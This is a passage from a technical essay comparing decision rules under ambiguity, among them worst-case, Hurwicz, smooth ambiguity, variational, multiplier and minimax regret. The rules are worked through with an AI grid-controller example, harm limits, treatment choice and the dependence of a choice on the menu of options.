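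Ambiguity explains the choice of the detour only while data are scarce. Once the crash probability is well known, the planner rejects the short route because it focuses on the tail. Löhr and colleagues also did not include a Bayesian planner. With a uniform prior, a Bayesian who had seen a cell eight times without a crash would put its crash probability at 0.1, the correct figure, rather than 0. The result also depended on the detour being well explored. Each of its cells appeared 1,000 times in the data, and their small remaining ambiguities still added up to a worst-case crash probability of 0.046. With fewer observations, the credal planner would have had no route it could treat as safe.

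The sacrifice is smaller in a simulated hospital triage. The system sends each patient home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care, and the worst mistake, with a loss of 20, is sending home a patient with sepsis. Only about 6 of the 120 septic patients in the training data had an unusual presentation. Compared with a standard classifier, the credal method cut the average loss in the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean loss from 1.63 to 1.97. The same decision rule applied to point estimates, or to credal sets from an older method, roughly tripled the mean loss because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. With 30 unusual cases in the data, the standard classifier's worst-case average fell to 7.4, and most of the credal method's advantage disappeared.

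In a test on medical images, Löhr and colleagues also varied the width of the credal sets directly. The narrowest sets gave the lowest mean loss on clean images but a higher tail loss. As the sets widened towards all possible distributions, the predictions approached equal probabilities for every class, whatever the image. This kept the tail loss low but made the mean loss much worse.

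## Rules that weigh the worst case against the rest of the set

Under the worst-case rule, a designer who finds the grid controller too cautious can make it less so only by narrowing the credal set, even if the evidence does not support doing so. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) describes the general problem. The worst-case rule fixes the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity at an extreme if the set represents only information. If the set also reflects that attitude, its size does not show how much the decision-maker knows.

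Other rules keep the set unchanged and represent caution with a separate parameter. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the Hurwicz rule uses the set directly, whereas the smooth rule also needs a prior over the set and the variational rule needs a penalty function.

### The Hurwicz rule

The Hurwicz rule, which dates back to work by Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, scores an act by a weighted average of its two extreme expectations:

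$$H_\alpha(a) = \alpha\, \underline{E}[X_a] + (1-\alpha)\, \overline{E}[X_a].$$

The weight on the worst case is α, so α = 1 gives the worst-case rule and α = 0 ranks acts by their upper expectations. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, call α a caution parameter and note that Daniel Ellsberg, whose 1961 thought experiments prompted much of the research on ambiguity, had already suggested a compromise of this kind.

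Full load scores $90 - 40\alpha$, Reduced load $63 - 8\alpha$ and Shutdown 60. The controller therefore runs the line at full load if α is below 0.75 and shuts it down if α is above 0.75. It never chooses Reduced load, which scores higher than Shutdown only when α is below 0.375, because Full load scores at least 75 in that range.

The worst-case rule is criticized for ignoring how good an act might be, and putting even a small weight on the upper expectation addresses this. If Full load's expectation at $p = 0.1$ were 900 instead of 90, the controller would choose it at any α below about 0.988. The rule also accepts Soares's tennis bet at a billion to one unless α is within about a billionth of 1. But sensitivity to the upper expectation can also be a weakness. If the set contains every distribution and Full load pays a million without a surge, the Hurwicz rule ranks it first even at α =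 0.9999, because of a distribution that nobody has ruled out.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, kept all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the worst-case rule except uncertainty aversion. They showed that such a decision-maker scores each act as a weighted average of its lowest and highest expectations over a set, with weights that may vary from act to act. To make the weights constant, they added an axiom requiring indifference between two acts whose expectations cover the same range. Full load and the hedging contract (which pays 140 after a surge and 40 otherwise) both have expectations ranging from 50 to 90, so they must count as equally good, although one pays most when the other pays least.

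Without uncertainty aversion, a hedge can score lower than the acts it combines. At α = 0.6, Full load and the contract score 66 each and half of each scores 70, so the controller prefers the hedge. At α = 0.4, Full load and the contract score 74 each and the hedge still scores 70, so the controller prefers either act alone.

Randomizing between acts can also raise the score when α is high enough. Utkin and Augustin work through a three-state example at α = 0.6 in which the two available acts score 4.2 and 4.0, but taking the first with probability 8/9 and the second with probability 1/9 scores 4.29. The grid controller has to commit to one setting, so it cannot randomize.

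### Why choices do not reveal α

An engineer could try to choose α by inferring it from the past decisions of experienced operators, but many combinations of α and a set of distributions lead to exactly the same choices.

The grid example makes this easy to see. At α = 0.6, an act that does worst at $p = 0.5$ gets the score it would have at $p = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. An act that does worst at $p = 0.1$ gets its score from $p = 0.26$. The controller therefore ranks every act that depends on the surge as a worst-case controller with the interval 0.26 to 0.34 would. These combinations also give the same ranking:

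| α | Interval for $p$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.567 | 0 to 0.6 |

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, worked out which combinations are equivalent. Let $P_1$ go with the weight $\alpha_1$ and $P_2$ with a larger weight $\alpha_2$, both weights above one half. Provided neither set is a single distribution, they give the same ranking exactly when utilities agree and

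$$P_1 = \gamma P_2 + (1-\gamma)P_2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1}{2\alpha_1 - 1}.$$

The right-hand side of the first equation extends the line between each pair of members of $P_2$. For $\alpha_1 = 0.6$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\gamma$ is 3, which stretches the interval 0.26–0.34 to 0.1–0.5. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, adds that the possible values of α always form a closed interval. Unless α is one half, the largest possible set includes a distribution that gives some event a probability of zero, as the interval 0 to 0.6 does here.

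The combinations stop being equivalent once evidence arrives. The controller with α = 1 starts with the interval 0.26–0.34, and the one with α = 0.6 starts with 0.1–0.5. If the sensor described earlier sounds its alarm and both controllers update every distribution by Bayes' rule, the intervals become about 0.58–0.67 and 0.31–0.80. Full load now scores 32.7 for the first controller and 39.7 for the second. The first would therefore accept a sure 35 instead and the second would not, although they would have made the same choices before the alarm. Frick and colleagues give a three-state example of the same problem. An operator's past choices can therefore determine how the controller should rank its current options without determining how it should respond to new data.

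The ambiguity of α also causes a problem for the axioms. Ghirardato and colleagues derive the set from the decision-maker's own preferences. One act is unambiguously better than another if it stays better when both are mixed with any third act, and the set contains the distributions that agree with all such comparisons. For the controller with α = 0.6, that procedure returns 0.26–0.34. The controller takes the worst case over this set, so the revealed weight is 1, not 0.6. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues showed in *The α-MEU model* that the problem is general by proving that, with finitely many states, a Hurwicz preference satisfies the axioms only if α is 0 or 1.

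Frick and colleagues avoid this by using a second preference relation, which records only the comparisons that the decision-maker finds uncontroversial. That relation determines the set, and the forced choices then determine α. Under the main axiom linking the two relations, one act must be chosen over another if it is more secure and has more potential, meaning that its lower and upper expectations over the set are both at least as high. Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry*, show that when the same situation repeats, bets on long-run frequencies also reveal which distributions matter to the decision-maker. For the grid, these would be bets on the share of evenings with a surge over many years.

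An AI with a written specification is an easier case than a person, because an auditor can read the credal set directly. The difficulty remains for anyone who tries to learn α from human decisions or audit a system from its behaviour alone.

### Reducing the Hurwicz rule to the worst case

Kosoy, whose defence of the worst-case rule appeared earlier, has shown that the choice made by a Hurwicz agent is always also the choice of some worst-case agent. Let $a^*$ be the act with the highest Hurwicz score, and let $P^*$ be the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ under which $a^*$ does best. Now shrink the set towards $P^*$:

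$$\mathcal{P}_\alpha = \{\alpha P + (1-\alpha)P^* : P \in \mathcal{P}\}.$$

The lower expectation of any act over the new set is

$$\alpha \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[X_a] + (1-\alpha)\, E_{P^*}[X_a].$$

This cannot exceed the act's Hurwicz score, because $E_{P^*}[X_a]$ is at most the act's upper expectation. The two are equal for $a^*$. Since $a^*$ had the highest Hurwicz score, no act can score higher, so the worst-case rule on the smaller set also selects $a^*$.

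In the grid example with α = 0.6, $a^*$ is Full load and $P^*$ is $p = 0.1$. The lower end of the interval stays at 0.1 and the upper end moves to $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. Full load scores 66 either way, ahead of Shutdown at 60.

The interval 0.1–0.34 is wider than the 0.26–0.34 that reproduces the full Hurwicz ranking, because Kosoy's construction preserves only which option is chosen. The hedging contract has a Hurwicz score of 66, but its lower expectation over the wider interval is 50. However, the construction works for sets of any shape, whereas with three or more states there may be no single set on which the worst-case rule reproduces the full ranking.

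The reduction lets people who already accept the Hurwicz rule go on using a theory built for worst-case agents. Kosoy does not present it as an argument for the rule. The translation changes the prior, which matters for learning theories that use a simplicity prior, one that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If the utility function is simple and α is not too small, the translated prior is still a simplicity prior. If the utility function is complicated, the translation can bias the prior heavily.

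The reduction does not justify the smaller set as a description of the evidence. The engineer has no new reason to exclude a surge probability of 0.45, at which Full load has an expected payoff of 55, below its score of 66. The score is therefore no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the true expected payoff. The smaller set also depends on which acts are available, because its construction starts from the act the Hurwicz rule has already chosen.

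### The smooth ambiguity rule

The Hurwicz rule uses only the two ends of an act's range. The smooth rule of Klibanoff and colleagues takes in the distributions between them as well. For finitely many distributions $P_i$ with weights $\mu_i$ that add up to 1, an act scores

$$V(a) = \sum_i \mu_i\, \phi\big(E_{P_i}[X_a]\big),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is concave, an increase in a low expectation adds more to the score than an equal increase in a high one, which makes the decision-maker averse to ambiguity.

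A common choice is $\phi(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}$, where the coefficient λ measures aversion to ambiguity. Put equal weights on $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$. Shutdown and Full load then tie when

$$e^{-30\lambda} + e^{10\lambda} = 2,$$

which gives λ ≈ 0.061. Below that value the controller chooses Full load, and above it Shutdown. Reduced load never wins, because its average expectation is 59 and concavity can only lower its value from there. The table converts Full load's score into the sure payoff that the controller would find equally good.

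| λ | Sure payoff equivalent to Full load | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no aversion) | 70.0 | Full load |
| 0.01 | 68.0 | Full load |
| 0.03 | 64.3 | Full load |
| 0.061 | 60.0 | tie |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | Shutdown |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | Shutdown |

As λ grows, the value approaches 50, Full load's score under the worst-case rule.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three axioms. The first is that the decision-maker follows expected utility when betting on lotteries with known chances. The second is that the decision-maker also does so when betting on which distribution is right, such as betting that the true $p$ is 0.5. The third is that the decision-maker ranks an act equally with a bet that pays, under each distribution, the sure amount the act would be worth if that distribution were known. Full load therefore ranks equally with a bet that pays 90 if $p$ is 0.1 and 50 if $p$ is 0.5. The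 decision-maker may dislike a bet on which distribution is right more than a lottery with the same odds, and $\phi$ measures how much more.

The choice depends on the scale of the payoffs. If two identical lines depend on the same surge and the controller must set both the same way, all payoffs double and the switch to Shutdown comes at λ ≈ 0.030. A controller with λ = 0.05 would therefore run a single line at full load but shut down both lines if there were two. The Hurwicz rule gives the same answer in both cases. Dependence on scale also makes the coefficient hard to measure. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) explains that the coefficient and the scale of utility enter the rule only as a product, so nobody can infer the coefficient from choices without first fixing the scale.

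### Whether the weights bring back a single distribution

The smooth rule requires weights that the engineer's evidence does not supply. Such weights can always be used to average the distributions in the set into one, so using a set may seem to achieve nothing. For example, equal weights on 0.1 and 0.5 give $p = 0.3$.

This describes the controller's behaviour correctly only if $\phi$ is linear, in which case the controller maximises the expected payoff at $p = 0.3$. With a concave $\phi$, it gives different values to some options that an expected-payoff maximiser would value equally. At λ = 0.061, it values Full load the same as a sure 60, but it values a fair coin flip that pays 50 or 90 at 70, because the odds are known. Its choice also depends on how the weight is spread. If the engineer spreads the weight evenly over the whole interval instead of putting half at each end, the average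 is still 0.3, but the λ at which the controller switches from Full load to Shutdown rises from 0.061 to about 0.215.

That result also makes the objection harder to answer if it is read as a claim about evidence. Specifying a single distribution required only one number, $p$, whereas the smooth rule requires a distribution over $p$. Two even-handed distributions over the same interval put the switch at values of λ that differ by a factor of 3.5, and an engineer who could not defend 0.3 as the chance of a surge may find it no easier to defend either distribution.

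Klibanoff and colleagues reply with the example of a manager who guesses that a particular expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed, but knows that this guess is much less reliable than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery. The manager still uses the guess, but more cautiously. On this view the weights can be uncertain, and $\phi$ compensates by making the decision more cautious.

We can check how well it compensates by varying the weight on $p = 0.5$. At λ = 0 the controller chooses Full load unless that weight exceeds 0.75. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.36, and at λ = 0.5 it is below 0.01. The choice becomes insensitive to the weights only when λ is so high that almost any weight on the bad case leads to Shutdown, and by then the rule is nearly the worst-case rule. At moderate values of λ, the rule is a useful compromise for a designer with weak but real information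 about the distributions, such as the past accuracy of several forecasters. But if the designer has only the interval, the weights have to be made up, and the result depends on them.

### Variational and multiplier rules

A designer may be willing to say that some distributions are less plausible than others without assigning them probabilities. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) characterised a family of rules that use this kind of information. An act scores

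$$V(a) = \min_P \big\{ E_P[X_a] + c(P) \big\},$$

where the penalty $c(P)$ is zero for at least one distribution and larger for less plausible ones. The minimum still looks for the distribution that is worst for the act, but an implausible distribution has to be bad enough to make up for its penalty. If the penalty is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside, the rule is the worst-case rule on that set.

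Let the penalty be $k(p - 0.3)^2$ over the interval 0.1 to 0.5. For Full load, the minimum of $100(1-p) + k(p-0.3)^2$ is at $p = 0.3 + 50/k$ as long as this is no more than 0.5, and the score is

$$V(\text{Full load}) = 70 - \frac{2500}{k} \qquad (k \ge 250).$$

At $k = 250$ this equals 60, so the controller chooses Full load once $k$ exceeds 250. For smaller $k$ the minimum stays at $p = 0.5$, the score is $50 + 0.04k$, and the controller shuts the line down. Reduced load never scores more than 59.

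The centre of the penalty matters at least as much as $k$. With the centre at 0.2, Full load wins once $k$ exceeds about 111. With the centre at 0.4, no value of $k$ is enough, because Full load is worth only 60 there even without the penalty. The designer must therefore name a most plausible distribution, and a small error in that distribution can matter more than the choice of $k$.

The family gives up part of certainty independence, the axiom that a preference between two acts does not change when both are mixed with the same sure payoff. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, sets out a weaker version, in which changing the sure payoff cannot reverse the preference if its share of the mixture stays the same. Changing that share can reverse it, and so can changing the scale of the payoffs. At $k = 300$ the controller runs one line at full load, because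 Full load scores 61.7 and Shutdown 60. For two lines that depend on the same surge, Full load scores 112 and Shutdown 120, so the controller shuts both down. An operator may welcome more caution when more is at stake, but the controller's choice then depends on whether the software treats the lines as one decision or two.

The variational rule keeps some of the guarantee that made the worst-case rule attractive. It follows from the formula that if the true distribution is $P^*$, then

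$$E_{P^*}[X_a] \ge V(a) - c(P^*).$$

The true expected payoff can fall below the score, but by no more than the penalty on the true distribution. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* uses a penalty that suits a designer who worries that the credal set is wrong. The penalty is zero within a set of models and grows with distance from that set. If the penalty for $p$ above 0.5 is $1000(p-0.5)^2$, Full load scores 47.5, a little less than its worst case inside the interval. The controller is then more cautious than under the worst-case rule, and the bound still provides a floor on the expected payoff if the real chance of a surge is 0.55.

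The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced a widely used special case, the multiplier rule, in 2001. The decision-maker has a best guess $Q$ but does not fully trust it, and the penalty is θ times the relative entropy of $P$ with respect to $Q$:

$$V(a) = \min_P \big\{ E_P[X_a] + \theta R(P \,\|\, Q) \big\}, \qquad R(P \,\|\, Q) = E_P\!\left[\ln \frac{P}{Q}\right].$$

Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. A larger θ means more trust in the best guess. With a best guess of $p = 0.3$, the controller chooses Full load if θ is above about 115 and Shutdown otherwise. At the switching point, the minimizing surge probability is 0.51, just outside the engineer's interval. The rule has no hard boundary, so the interval has no effect unless the designer adds it separately.

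The multiplier rule is more open to the objection about single distributions than the smooth rule is. Its score can also be written as

$$V(a) = -\theta \ln E_Q\big[e^{-X_a/\theta}\big],$$

which ranks acts by expected utility under $Q$ alone, with a more concave utility function. When payoffs depend only on the surge, a controller with θ = 100 behaves exactly like one that is certain that $p = 0.3$ and dislikes risk. Strzalecki shows that this is what sets the multiplier rule apart from other variational rules. It is the only kind that satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result in some states, that shared result must not affect their ranking. The decision-maker can still respond to ambiguity by treating lotteries with known chances less cautiously than surges. But a designer who adopts the rule has gone back to one distribution and a degree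 of distrust in it.

### Sets ranked by confidence

In 2013, the decision theorist Brian Hill proposed another way to use graded information. His rule replaces the single credal set with a family of nested sets, ordered by how confident the decision-maker is that the truth lies inside. The decision-maker takes the worst case over one of these sets, using a larger set when the stakes are higher.

Suppose the engineer is fairly confident that $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.35, more confident that it is between 0.15 and 0.45, and most confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.5. The lower expectation of full load over these intervals is 65, 55 and 50 respectively. The controller runs the line at full load when the stakes require only the narrowest interval, and shuts it down otherwise.

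This requires less than the smooth rule does, because the engineer only has to rank the sets, not weight their members. When a posterior is available, Bengio and colleagues' plausibility parameter, described earlier, produces a nested family of sets automatically. But somebody still has to define the stakes and decide how wide a set each level of stakes requires. Those decisions play the role of α in the Hurwicz rule but, unlike α, an operator can discuss them in terms of particular losses.

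### Ranking only the acts that pass the harm limit

With fixed parameters, the Hurwicz, smooth, variational and multiplier rules score each act independently of the others, so removing the acts that fail the harm limit does not change the order of the rest. Under the limit of 0.005, which excludes Full load, a Hurwicz controller chooses Reduced load if α is below 0.375 and Shutdown if α is above it. The smooth rule with equal weights, the variational rule centred on 0.3 and the multiplier rule with a best guess of 0.3 all choose Shutdown at every level of caution.

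For confidence-ranked sets, the specification has to set whether the controller measures the stakes before or after applying the limit, because the order can change the decision. Suppose the stakes are the gap between the best and worst available payoffs, which is 100 with Full load on the list and 20 without it. Suppose also that the controller uses the interval 0.18–0.22 for low stakes and 0.1–0.5 for high stakes. If it measures the stakes before applying the limit, it uses the wide interval and shuts the line down. If it measures them afterwards, it uses the narrow interval, where Reduced load has a lower expectation of 60.6, and runs the line at reduced load.

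Parameters that make the ranking less cautious must not also make the safety test less cautious. Full load's worst-case probability of harm is 0.01, but a Hurwicz average with α = 0.3 would be 0.0044, which passes the limit of 0.005. The smaller interval from Kosoy's reduction has a similar effect. With a limit of 0.008, Full load would pass at $p = 0.34$, where its probability of harm is 0.0068, but fail at $p = 0.5$. A distribution can also have little effect on the test if it gets almost no weight or if a penalty discounts the harm it predicts. The safety test therefore has to use the original set, or the widest set under Hill's approach, whatever the controller uses to rank payoffs.

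The axioms behind all of these rules include continuity, so a small enough chance of a bad act should never reverse a strict preference. A harm limit can violate continuity, because an act that exactly meets the limit fails it once any chance of a more harmful act is mixed in, whatever the payoff. A designer who combines a harm limit with one of these rules can use the theorems to justify the ranking of the permitted acts, but needs a separate argument for the limit.

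## Minimising the largest regret

Shutting the line down forgoes 30 units of expected payoff if the surge probability is 0.1. The minimax regret rule counts such losses directly, because it scores an act by how far it falls short of the best act available. If $M$ is the menu, meaning the list of available acts, the regret of act $a$ under distribution $P$ is

$$R_M(a, P) = \max_{b \in M} E_P[X_b] - E_P[X_a],$$

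and the rule chooses the act for which $\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R_M(a, P)$ is smallest. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, describes this as targeting the largest opportunity loss relative to the best strategy under each distribution. Regret is a convex function of the distribution, so its maximum falls at a corner of the set.

| Act | Regret at $p = 0.1$ | Regret at $p = 0.5$ | Largest regret |
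|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reduced load | 27 | 5 | 27 |
| Shutdown | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The rule selects Full load. Whichever distribution in the set is right, Full load's expected payoff is within 10 of the best available. This guarantee limits only the shortfall, and the expected payoff may still be as low as 50.

### The best act or the best outcome

Leonard Savage proposed an earlier version in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. His rule compares each act with the best act in each state, as if the controller could have known whether a surge was coming. The best act is Shutdown if there is a surge and Full load otherwise. The largest regrets are then 60 for Full load, 35 for Reduced load and 40 for Shutdown, so the rule selects Reduced load. The rule uses no probabilities, so the engineer's evidence about $p$ doesn't affect the choice.

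Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, use a version between the two. They average the state-by-state regrets under each distribution and then take the largest average for each act, which gives 30, 33 and 36. This also selects Full load, but the figures are higher because they include the value of knowing in advance whether a surge will come. That value varies with the probability of a surge, from 6 at $p = 0.1$ to 20 at $p = 0.5$, so this version can disagree with the one that measures shortfall from the best act. If the interval ran from 0.1 to 0.6, the largest shortfalls would be 20, 27 and 30, which favours Full load, while the largest average regrets would be 36, 33 and 36, which favours Reduced load.

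Comparing acts under each distribution suits the grid better, because regret then measures what the controller loses by not knowing $p$, which is the ambiguity, rather than by failing to foresee a chance event. This is also Savage's rule with distributions in place of states, and econometricians have often set up the problem this way.

### Why the rule is less cautious

The worst-case rule evaluates Full load at $p = 0.5$, where its expectation is 10 lower than Shutdown's. The regret rule compares that 10 with the 30 by which Shutdown falls short of Full load at $p = 0.1$. If Full load's expectation at $p = 0.1$ were 900, Shutdown's largest regret would rise to 840.

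If the upper end of the interval rises above 0.67, Full load's largest regret exceeds 27 and the regret rule switches to Reduced load. The Hurwicz rule never selects this compromise when all three settings are available.

The worst-case and regret rules also differ in how they treat payoffs that no act can affect. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) points out that worst-case rules based on losses are sensitive to a constant term that cancels out of regret. Suppose an insurer pays the operator 100 after any surge, whatever the setting. Full load is then worth 100 at every $p$, and the lowest expectations of Reduced load and Shutdown are 73 and 70. The worst-case rule therefore selects Full load, so its choice depends on whether the accounts include the insurance. The regrets are still 10, 27 and 30. A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the insurance hedges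 the risk of running the line. That is a good reply if the operator cares about total income, but the designer must then list every source of income that varies with the surge.

### A rejected option that changes the choice

Suppose the controller can also put the line on Standby, reserving its capacity for emergency sales that bring in 200 after a surge and nothing otherwise. Standby's expected payoff is $200p$, which is 20 at $p = 0.1$ and 100 at $p = 0.5$.

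| Act | Regret at $p = 0.1$ | Regret at $p = 0.5$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Reduced load | 27 | 45 | 45 |
| Shutdown | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Standby | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The rule rejects Standby, which has the largest regret of the four acts. But adding Standby raises the standard at $p = 0.5$ from 60 to 100, and this changes the rule's choice from Full load to Shutdown, even though no payoff or probability of the original three acts has changed.

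Adding an option can also lead the rule to choose a riskier act. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot carrying cupcakes has fallen downstairs and doesn't know whether it has broken one or ten. It can continue, which gains 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are; go back for new cupcakes, which yields 0; or check first, which lowers its payoff by 4,999. The largest regret from checking is 4,999, the lowest of the three. Halpern and Leung then add an act that gains or loses 20,000 in the same two cases. This raises the largest regret from checking to 14,999, while that from continuing is 10,000, so the robot continues without checking.

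### What the axioms keep and give up

Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, derived minimax regret with a set of distributions from preference axioms. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought several such models into one framework. Both calculate regret in each state and then average it, but the conditions below also hold for shortfalls from the best act if each distribution is treated as a state. For any fixed menu, the minimax regret ranking satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the worst-case rule except certainty independence.

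The regret rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the ranking of two acts must not depend on which other acts are available, so a single preference order cannot describe the rule. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of a regret-minimising player who is indifferent between three of her four actions but, when one of those three becomes unavailable, strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other. The rule does satisfy a weaker condition, that adding an act that is never strictly best does not change the ranking of the others. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look attractive.

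However, the rule satisfies an independence condition that the worst-case rule violates. Mixing every act on the menu with the same further act, in the same proportion, shrinks all regrets by the same factor and so preserves their order. On a menu of only Full load and Reduced load, the largest regrets are 5 and 27. Mixing both acts half and half with the hedging contract reduces these to 2.5 and 13.5, so Full load remains preferred. The same mixture reversed the preference under the worst-case rule.

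With a single distribution, adding an act to the menu doesn't change how the existing acts rank, because it raises all their regrets by the same amount or not at all. Stoye uses this to detect ambiguity from behaviour, by identifying ambiguity with violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Researchers disagree about how serious those failures are. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that Chernoff gave no argument for this beyond his own intuition, and that the effect on welfare is what matters. When the rule selects a single act, no other act is at least as good in every state and better in some. Full load and Shutdown both meet this condition, so neither choice is a plain mistake. But Manski's reply concerns the quality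 of each decision taken separately, and a safety engineer also needs to know what can change the decision.

### When the AI generates its own options

Dominitz and Manski (2025) observe in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that decision theory normally takes the menu of options as given. An AI that plans has to search for its options, and under the regret rule, finding more options can change its choice even when it rejects the additional ones. A controller that stops searching before it finds Standby runs the line at full load, while one that searches longer shuts the line down. To reproduce the decision, an auditor needs the complete list of options as well as the credal set and the payoffs.

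Outsiders can exploit this. A trader who profits when the line is shut could offer the Standby contract, expecting the controller to decline it. Accepting the offer has to be the best act under some distribution in the set, so a worthless offer would not work. But even an attractive offer costs the trader nothing if the controller declines it.

One remedy is to fix the menu in advance so that the trader cannot change it. The designer must then decide whether to include Standby, and that decision determines what the controller does. A fixed menu also prevents the system from using good options that the designer did not foresee.

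A less restrictive remedy is to fix only the benchmark. The designer chooses a list $B$ of reference acts, and the controller measures the regret of every option, old or new, against the best act in $B$. If $B$ contains the three original settings, Standby has a largest regret of 70 and Full load remains the choice at 10. The ranking of two acts then no longer depends on what else the search has found. With $g(P)$ for the best expected payoff in $B$, minimising the largest regret is equivalent to maximising

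$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \big\{ E_P[X_a] + 90 - g(P) \big\},$$

where 90 is the highest value that $g$ takes. This is a variational rule. Its penalty is 0 at $p = 0.1$ and 30 at $p = 0.5$, so the rule discounts distributions under which even the best reference act does poorly, however plausible they are. The designer has removed the menu dependence but must now defend the choice of $B$, since including Standby in it would again lead to Shutdown.

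The harm limit partly solves this problem. Suppose Standby causes harm in 4 per cent of surges. Its worst-case probability of harm is then 0.02, which exceeds the limit of 0.015. If the controller measures regret only against acts that meet the limit, it ignores Standby and chooses Full load again. If Standby causes harm in only 1 per cent of surges, it meets the limit and the controller chooses Shutdown. The limit therefore stops unsafe acts from affecting the choice, but a safe act can still change the choice without being chosen itself.

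The choice also depends on whether the limit is applied before or after regret is calculated. Full load fails the limit of 0.005. Of the three original settings, this leaves Reduced load, with a largest regret of 5, and Shutdown, with 3, so the controller shuts down. If Full load stays in the benchmark although the controller may not choose it, the largest regrets are 27 and 30, so the controller runs the line at reduced load. Applying the limit first is easier to defend, because otherwise the payoff of a forbidden act biases the choice towards permitted acts that do well under the same distributions. However, applying it first means that a small revision to one act's estimated harm can reverse the order of two others if it moves that act across the limit.

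### Treatment choice

Economists have developed this rule most fully for choosing between treatments. Much of that work concerns partial identification, where even unlimited data of the available kind would only narrow a quantity to a range. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that policymakers can use such ranges to make coherent choices without picking one of the theories that fit the data.

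The worst-case rule can give a doctor no reason to look at clinical trial data. Suppose nothing is known in advance about the success rates of two treatments. In the worst state both rates are zero, so every way of using the data does equally badly. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" for this reason. Regret in that state is zero, so the regret rule depends on states where the choice matters. For two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the worse one times the resulting loss. As *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) emphasises, this treats wrongly adopting a new treatment and wrongly rejecting it symmetrically, whereas conventional tests cap only the probability of the first error.

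When a trial assigns similar numbers of participants to each treatment, the regret rule is close to choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov compared that procedure with common hypothesis tests over a wide range of sample sizes and found that its largest regret was always much smaller.

Policy reforms raise a similar problem. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are now and how many would prefer a new policy, but not how strongly. The worst-case rule keeps the status quo however many people favour the change. The regret rule adopts the new policy if the share in favour exceeds average welfare under the status quo, where welfare is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

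The same openness to untried options means that an option can win because little is known about it, which is a serious drawback where an untested act might do damage that the payoffs leave out. Manski reanalysed data on young offenders in Utah, where judges had confined 11 per cent. Within two years, 23 per cent of those confined and 41 per cent of the rest had committed no new offence. Nobody knows how either group would have fared under the other sentence. If the state confined everyone, the proportion committing no new offence could be anywhere from about 3 to 92 per cent, and if it confined no one, from about 36 to 47 per cent. The largest regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one, so the regret rule favours confining everyone, while the worst-case rule favours confining no one. For two options whose ranges vary independently, the regret rule picks the one with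 the higher midpoint, as the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 would.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, examine a case in which the minimax regret rule seems to go against the evidence. In a trial with 1,100 patients, 550 of 1,000 recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 on the new one. For this design, the rule compares how far the number of recoveries in each group exceeds half the group's size. It selects the old treatment, by 50 to 49, although the recovery rates are 55 per cent for the old and 99 per cent for the new. To justify that choice after seeing the data, a Bayesian would need a prior under which the two rates differ by only about 2 percentage points. The design assigns patients by fair coin tosses, so a split of 1,000 to 100 would almost never occur, and the rule minimises regret averaged over all possible samples. But Lim and Park also simulated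 1,000-patient trials and found that disagreements between the rule and a standard test are not negligible, particularly when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

### Regret in learning theory

In learning theory, regret is usually the difference between the total the best fixed act would have earned over $T$ rounds and the total the learner earned. A hostile environment can make every learner's payoff low, so a guarantee on payoff would mean little. Researchers therefore judge algorithms by upper bounds on regret.

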